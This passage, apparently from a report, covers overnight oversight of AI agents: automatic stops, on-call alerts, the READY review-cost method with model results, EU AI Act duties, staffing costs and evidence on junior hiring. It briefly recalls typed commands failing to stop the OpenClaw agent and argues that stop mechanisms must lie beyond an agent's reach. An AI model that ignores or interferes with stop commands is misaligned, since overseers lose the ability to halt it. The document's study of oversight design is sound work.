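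Automatic stops end a run when something looks wrong. Auto mode halts after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total, and prompts the user for a decision. If the agent is running in a mode that can't prompt the user, the software ends the run. A company could also stop an agent that issues three times as many refunds as usual. False stops are the main drawback, since a halted agent may do nothing more until morning. Slowing the agent down or cutting it off from sensitive systems first can be better. The stopping mechanism should also be out of the agent's reach, unlike the typed commands that failed to stop OpenClaw.

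An alert can bring in a person's judgment, but the company has to pay someone to be on call, and that person loses sleep. If the company with 50 agents sent an alert for each of its 116 blocked actions, the phone of the person on call would ring every eight minutes. The company would have to wake her only for something more serious, such as an agent reaching its spending cap. The alert should go to one named person, with a deputy if she doesn't answer, because a message to a group is easy to ignore, as Knight Capital found with its 97 emails. She also needs the authority to stop the agent and a way to do it from home.

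### READY: finding the cheapest review that is good enough

None of these limits tells a company how many of an agent's results people should check. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, offer a way to work it out. Most of them work at Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers. Their method, called READY, looks for the cheapest form of supervision that reaches a chosen level of reliability. In its simplest version, the agent finishes each case and states how confident it is. The company accepts results above a certain confidence and sends the rest to a person. The reliability of agent and reviewer together is

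R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where *c* is the share of cases the company accepts without review, *a* is the share of those that are right, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. If every review costs the same, the cheapest arrangement is the one that sends the fewest cases to people.

The method has four stages:

1. The agent works through sample cases with known answers, and the software records each result and the agent's stated confidence.
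2. Using half of the cases, the software looks for the confidence cut-off that needs the least review and still beats the target by a safety margin.
3. The company fixes that cut-off and tries it on the other half.
4. The agent qualifies only if its result would still meet the target after allowing for chance, at 95% confidence.

The researchers tested 16 systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether an intensive care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. They set a target of 76% and assumed that human reviewers get 90% of cases right. Five of the systems show how much the results varied:

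| System | Right without any review | Cases sent to a person | Right with review | Lowest reviewer accuracy at which it qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 66.1% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 76.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | Does not qualify |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needs about a third more human review. Sonnet 5's stated confidence is a better guide to which of its answers are wrong. Out of 1,000 cases, the company would accept 704 of Sonnet 5's answers unread, and about 590 of those would be right. People would review the other 296 and get about 266 right, for a total of about 856 correct answers.

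Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, so no cut-off separated its good answers from its bad ones well enough. It qualified only because people reviewed all its answers, which defeats the purpose of using an agent. GLM-5.2 needed very little review, but it beat the target so narrowly that the result could be due to chance.

The weakest part of the test is its assumption that reviewers are right 90% of the time, which the researchers did not measure. If reviewers were right only 80% of the time, three of the 15 systems that qualified, including GPT-5.4, would fail with the same cut-offs. Tired or overloaded reviewers could easily be that much less accurate. The assumption also makes any target above 90% impossible to meet. The 76% target is modest, since a shop that got 24% of its refunds wrong would soon be in trouble.

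The agents in this test only read records and gave answers, so the review could wait until morning without harm. Chatrath and colleagues explain how to extend the method to agents that people interrupt partway through a task, but they did not test this extension. The test also counted all errors as equally bad, although the method lets a company set a separate limit on serious ones.

### Does anybody have to be awake?

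People can't approve everything an agent does, and guidance for companies that deploy agents increasingly reflects this. In May 2026 researchers, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety. The consensus they published in July, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, came with ten principles for managing agents. Under the principle on human oversight, people should make decisions at defined points, depending on how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. A company can combine approval, monitoring, batch review and checks by other AI systems, and may relax approval rules as an agent proves reliable.

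The principles are voluntary, and this one doesn't require anyone to be awake, because batches can be reviewed the next morning. Under a separate principle, people must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point, and the agent must not be able to interfere. An engineer with a phone by her bed could meet that standard if she could stop the agent from home, but not if the only stop button were in a locked office.

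The EU AI Act is binding, but its oversight duties cover only systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. The duties would not normally apply to the shop's refund agent. Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, which includes overriding its output and stopping it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These organisations must also follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it appears to pose a serious risk.

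The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before that. According to the National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. As of December 2026, neither article yet obliges a company to supervise an agent at night.

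Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 explicitly requires a person to be awake while an agent runs. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use, with measures suited to its risks, autonomy and setting. A system running at 3 a.m. is in use, so the means of stopping it must work then too. A company would struggle to call its oversight effective if the only employee responsible for it turned off her phone at night. If an agent sorts job applications overnight and a recruiter reads its recommendations before rejecting anyone, probably nobody needs to be awake. If it sends the rejections itself, the case for having someone on call is much stronger. Article 26 would also oblige the company to provide constant supervision if the maker's instructions required it. No court has tested this reading, since the duties don't yet apply.

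The Act is more specific about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Even this rule doesn't require them to be on duty around the clock, as long as no one acts on a match until they have confirmed it.

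## Staffing round the clock: shifts, on-call duty and entry-level jobs

A company that wants somebody awake whenever its agents run, day and night, has to cover 168 hours a week, which takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If holidays, sickness and training take up 15% of their paid time, the company needs about five people (4.2 ÷ 0.85). A company that ends its night shift will often still have to pay somebody to be on call, so comparing an agent's price with five salaries can overstate the savings.

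### What one post costs

Suppose a firm keeps one security analyst at a desk at all times, and an hour of work costs £30, including tax, holidays and sick leave. (The wages and agent costs in this example are invented.) The post costs about £262,000 a year. The firm decides to staff the desk for 40 office hours a week and to cover the other 128 with an agent and somebody on call.

| Cover for nights and weekends | Cost a year |
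|---|---|
| **Analyst at the desk**, 6,656 hours at £30 | **£199,680** |
| Agent, including software and running costs | £60,000 |
| On-call allowance, 6,656 hours at £5 | £33,280 |
| Checking the agent's work, two hours each weekday at £30 | £15,600 |
| **Agent and on-call cover, before any calls** | **£108,880** |

The firm saves £90,800 a year if there are no calls. If each call costs £90, for an hour's work and two hours' rest the next morning, the saving disappears at about 1,009 calls a year. That is nearly three a night, and people would be too exhausted to do a normal day's work well before calls became that frequent.

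The saving also disappears if the agent costs about £151,000 a year instead of £60,000, or if its mistakes cost £90,800 more than the night analysts' mistakes. A firm that used to close at night has no night wages to save, so it would pay almost £109,000 more than before and would have to recover that through better service or fewer successful attacks.

Once the night shift is gone, the firm needs only 1.2 analysts during office hours, so the same person would be on call almost every night. To share on-call nights among five people, the firm has to find useful daytime work for the other analysts, train some of its IT staff to answer the calls, or pay an outside provider.

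Larger teams can save money more easily. A firm that uses an agent to cut its night team from six analysts to two saves about £800,000 a year in wages and still has somebody awake to stop the agent. The last person left on a shift is the hardest to replace. In a warehouse, that person may also be the only one who can free a stuck robot, and at Torrance people still have to load the grid and pack the orders.

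### When waiting for a call counts as work

The £5 allowance is based on the assumption that waiting at home isn't work. In the EU, whether it counts as work depends on how much it restricts the worker. The Working Time Directive generally limits work to an average of 48 hours a week and requires 11 hours of unbroken rest a day. Time spent dealing with a call counts as work, but the EU's Court of Justice has needed several cases to decide when the waiting itself does.

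In the Jaeger case (2003), the court ruled that a doctor who has to stay at the hospital is working all night, even while he sleeps. In Matzak (2018), it reached the same conclusion about a Belgian firefighter who waited at home but had to reach his station within eight minutes. Two judgments in March 2021 set out a general test, under which waiting counts as work if the employer's demands very significantly limit what the worker can do with the time. National courts apply the test by considering how quickly the worker must respond and how often the calls come.

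On-call time probably counts as rest for an analyst who has an hour to open her laptop and gets one call a month, but it probably counts as work if she must respond within a few minutes. Fast responses limit the damage from a faulty agent, so the most useful on-call duty is also the most likely to count as work.

If all 128 hours counted toward the 48-hour weekly limit, an analyst who already worked 40 hours a week could take only eight of them. The firm would need 16 such analysts to share the rota, although some countries let workers agree to exceed the limit. National law and contracts determine the pay for these hours, not the directive.

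### Do agents shorten the working day?

An agent that prepares work overnight could let people go home earlier, or sleep at normal hours instead of working nights. But the working day was already spreading into the evening. Microsoft's 2025 report on the "infinite workday" found that meetings after 8 p.m. had increased by 16% in a year. The report came out before always-on agents such as Scout and Dots, so they can't have caused the increase.

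Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months in 2025 studying an American technology company with about 200 employees. They reported in *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026 that people who used generative AI worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. Some sent one last prompt before leaving their desks so the AI could work while they were away. The study covered only one company, but the habit is easy to understand, and an agent that can run all night gives people a stronger reason to check on it at bedtime.

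SOC staff also seem to fill the time they save with other work. The security automation company Swimlane surveyed 500 security workers and leaders in the US and the UK whose organisations used AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development*, 43% said they spent less time on repetitive work and more on broader responsibilities. They may well prefer the new work, since 88% said AI had made their jobs more satisfying, but they don't necessarily finish earlier.

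Supervising several agents at once can be tiring even during office hours. A column in The Irish Times describes "AI brain fry", the mental overload of keeping track of agents that work fast and run nonstop. Brian Elliott, a former executive at Google and Slack, told the columnist he had heard people say engineers should use ten agents at once. He has learned to run no more than two or three. That is one person's limit, and it probably depends on how often the agents need input.

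Warehouse robots can also set a pace that people struggle to match. JawaPos.com's *Amazon Kerahkan 1 Juta Robot di Gudang* (2026), an Indonesian report, describes a study in *ILR Review* that compared Amazon's robotic warehouses with its older ones. The robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more of the less severe kind, such as strains. The study used data from 2016 to 2019, so it is weak evidence about Amazon's newest robots. It also doesn't separate out the night shift, when tired workers might find the pace harder.

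### Amazon's 600,000 avoided hires

In October 2025 the New York Times reported on internal documents from Amazon, which has about 1.2 million employees in the US. Amazon's automation team expected the company to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the US by 2027, with the number reaching 600,000 by 2033. TRT World's *Amazon bets on ‘cobots’* gives the expected saving as $12.6 billion between 2025 and 2027. Hindustan Times' *Amazon plans to replace more than half-a-million US jobs with robots* dates the 600,000 figure to 2027, which appears to be a mistake.

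The 600,000 are people Amazon would otherwise have hired as it grew, so it could reach that number without dismissing anybody. Executives had told the board they hoped to sell twice as many products by 2033 without adding to the US workforce. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, told the New York Times that if the plans worked, Amazon would become a "net job destroyer". His claim goes further than the plan, which was to keep the workforce from growing, though shops that lose sales to Amazon might cut jobs.

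Amazon disputes that the documents describe its plans. Black Enterprise's *Amazon Has Plans To Shift 600K Jobs To Robots* quotes a spokesperson, Kelly Nantel, who said they reflected "the perspective of just one team" and not the company's overall hiring strategy. *Amazon’s layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question* (Del Rey, 2025) reports an earlier, stronger claim by Tye Brady, chief technologist at Amazon Robotics. Asked about a warehouse with 1,000 employees, Brady told Del Rey that it would still have at least that many as robots took on more work. He reasoned that robots let a site process more orders, and more orders bring more exceptions for people to handle.

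Amazon also points to its seasonal recruitment. In October 2026 it announced plans to hire more than 300,000 people for the holidays, 20% more than in 2025, according to Mint's *Amazon plans to recruit over 300,000 workers for holiday season*. Other retailers were cutting back, and the industry's holiday hiring may have been its weakest since 2008. But many of Amazon's recruits leave after the holidays and others replace people who have quit, so this hiring doesn't necessarily mean that its workforce is growing.

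Total headcount is a better test. Amazon had about 1.576 million employees worldwide at the end of 2025, according to Business News This Week's *Long-Term Employment Outlook for Amazon Employees in the Robot Era*, up about 1% from 1.56 million a year earlier. That fits a plan to grow without adding many people. It doesn't show that robots are the reason, because the figure covers all of Amazon, including the corporate offices, where the company announced about 14,000 job cuts in October 2025.

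Brady's claim is about individual warehouses, and the evidence about them tends to contradict it. Del Rey cites a Wall Street Journal analysis that found Amazon had fewer employees per facility than at any time in the previous 16 years. Some of that decline comes from the many small delivery sites Amazon has opened, which need fewer people with or without robots. None of these figures shows how many people work at night, so we can't tell from them whether the robots have made night shifts smaller.

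### The 19% gap among young workers

If companies avoid hiring, people looking for their first job are affected first. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how far language models could take over their tasks, then tracked employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026.

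Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. The 19% gap means that the exposed occupations ended with 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose. Companies mostly hired fewer young people and did not push more of them out, much as Amazon envisaged for its warehouses in its documents.

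The size of the gap depends on which other factors the comparison controls for. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, which gives a slightly different starting figure. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap for ages 22–25 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 18 points | 11 to 25 |
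| Remote work | 15 points | 6 to 24 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 points | −1 to 19 |
| Remote work, degrees and interest rates | 8 points | −3 to 19 |

With all three, the gap could be due to chance. But allowing for education may remove part of AI's own effect, because the jobs that language models do best are often graduate jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. They also found that the gap was larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys, and exposed and less exposed jobs had begun to diverge in some ways before ChatGPT was released.

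Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that remote work is the better explanation. It makes new employees harder to supervise and train, so employers may prefer people who already know the job. The effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate because they fall largely on the same occupations. Software developers rank near the top in exposure to both, and electricians near the bottom.

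Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the share of new hires who were juniors. When they included both in the same calculation, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often too small to distinguish from zero.

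That seems to contradict the second row of the table, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's own measure and removed only about a sixth of the gap. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues count young people in jobs, while Lambert and Schindler measure the junior share of new hires, using data that stop in 2025. Remote work alone doesn't easily explain why the gap in the payroll records widened from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026, several years after the rush to remote work.

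Other evidence points to remote work as a cause. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026), a New York Fed analysis, estimates that remote work explains 64% of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates. The Harvard economist David Deming points out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared. EPI's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen for young people with and without degrees, although those without degrees are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

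Graduate unemployment may not have risen unusually. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports that Robert Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative increase among recent American graduates. This is compatible with the 19% gap, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now works in a café counts as employed.

Remote work probably accounts for much of the early decline in junior hiring, and AI for some of the change since then. But none of these studies measures agents or night work. Their exposure scores rate occupations and don't distinguish between a chatbot and an agent that runs unattended. Payroll records can show that a company employs fewer young customer service staff, but not whether the missing jobs were on the night shift. Finding out would require comparing staffing rotas before and after companies introduced agents, and no published study seems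 to have done this.

### Who will learn to supervise the agents?

Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. Half the managers, chosen at random, read that the work was standardised, and the rest read that it needed judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers who read about the more complex work were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, and they gave slightly more importance to human oversight. In general, managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of both beginners and experienced staff over the next two years, with a larger reduction for beginners.

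These are intentions, and managers may act differently when they have a real vacancy. Still, the answers suggest a problem, because many people learn to do complex work by doing standardised work first. An analyst who has closed a thousand harmless login alerts by hand has some idea what an ordinary login looks like. If an agent closes them all, she may have little basis for judging whether it is right about a serious one.

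In Swimlane's survey, carried out in August and September 2026, 24% of respondents thought AI had limited their ability to build skills. According to TechCentral.ie's *SOC staff generally pleased with AI’s impact, but worries remain*, 62% said it was helping them. People can be poor judges of this, since it is hard to notice a skill they never acquired. Job satisfaction doesn't help to detect the problem either, because it had improved for 92% of those who said AI was developing their skills and 91% of those who said it was limiting them.

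In the same survey, 92% were confident that they could spot an incorrect or incomplete recommendation from AI, but Swimlane did not test whether they could. Among leaders, 52% said they could manage more security work with AI, compared with 36% of practitioners. The two groups came from different organisations, so they may have been describing different systems.

Of the respondents, 47% expected the profession to become harder to enter. Most of them expected higher requirements for entry-level jobs, and only 10% of all respondents expected fewer opportunities for juniors to gain experience. Something similar may already have happened in software. Rost and Stephany cite a 2026 study by Westby and colleagues, who found that junior vacancies fell relative to senior ones after ChatGPT appeared, while the remaining junior jobs required more experience and problem-solving.

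But some employers are hiring more beginners, including 30% of the organisations in the Strike48 survey that Infosecurity Magazine reported. SOCs also still struggle to find skilled staff. Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS* reports that this was the most common answer when the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, asked practitioners about their main challenge in 2026, though only 14% chose it. Employers can be short of experienced people even when there are too few entry-level jobs, and having fewer of those jobs now will make the shortage of experienced people worse in a few years.

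On-call duty makes experience more important. A beginner on a staffed night shift can ask a colleague for help, but someone on call alone at 3 a.m. has to understand the system well enough to overrule it. Companies that replace night shifts with on-call rotas therefore need more people with the skills that first-level work used to teach.

Each company has a reason to leave the training of beginners to others. Lambert and Schindler describe a field experiment by the economist Amanda Pallais, in which hiring inexperienced workers produced useful public information about their abilities. This information helped the workers when they looked for their next job, but the first employer had paid to try them out. Employers therefore hire fewer beginners than would be best for everyone. If an agent also does the simple work that used to cover part of a beginner's wages, employers have even less reason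 to hire beginners.

A company could keep some of that work for training and estimate the cost. Suppose the firm in the earlier example shares its on-call duty among five experienced analysts, loses one a year and takes three years to train a replacement. It then needs three beginners in training at any time. If each investigates two alerts a day by hand, at the 75 minutes that Prophet Security's respondents reported, together they spend 7.5 hours a day on work the agent could do in minutes. At an assumed £20 an hour, that comes to £39,000 a year, or 43% of what the firm saved by ending its night shift, not counting the time senior analysts spend correcting them. The firm would recover some of this cost if the beginners reached their own verdicts before seeing the agent's, as Mitchell and colleagues advise supervisors to do, because they would sometimes catch the agent's mistakes.
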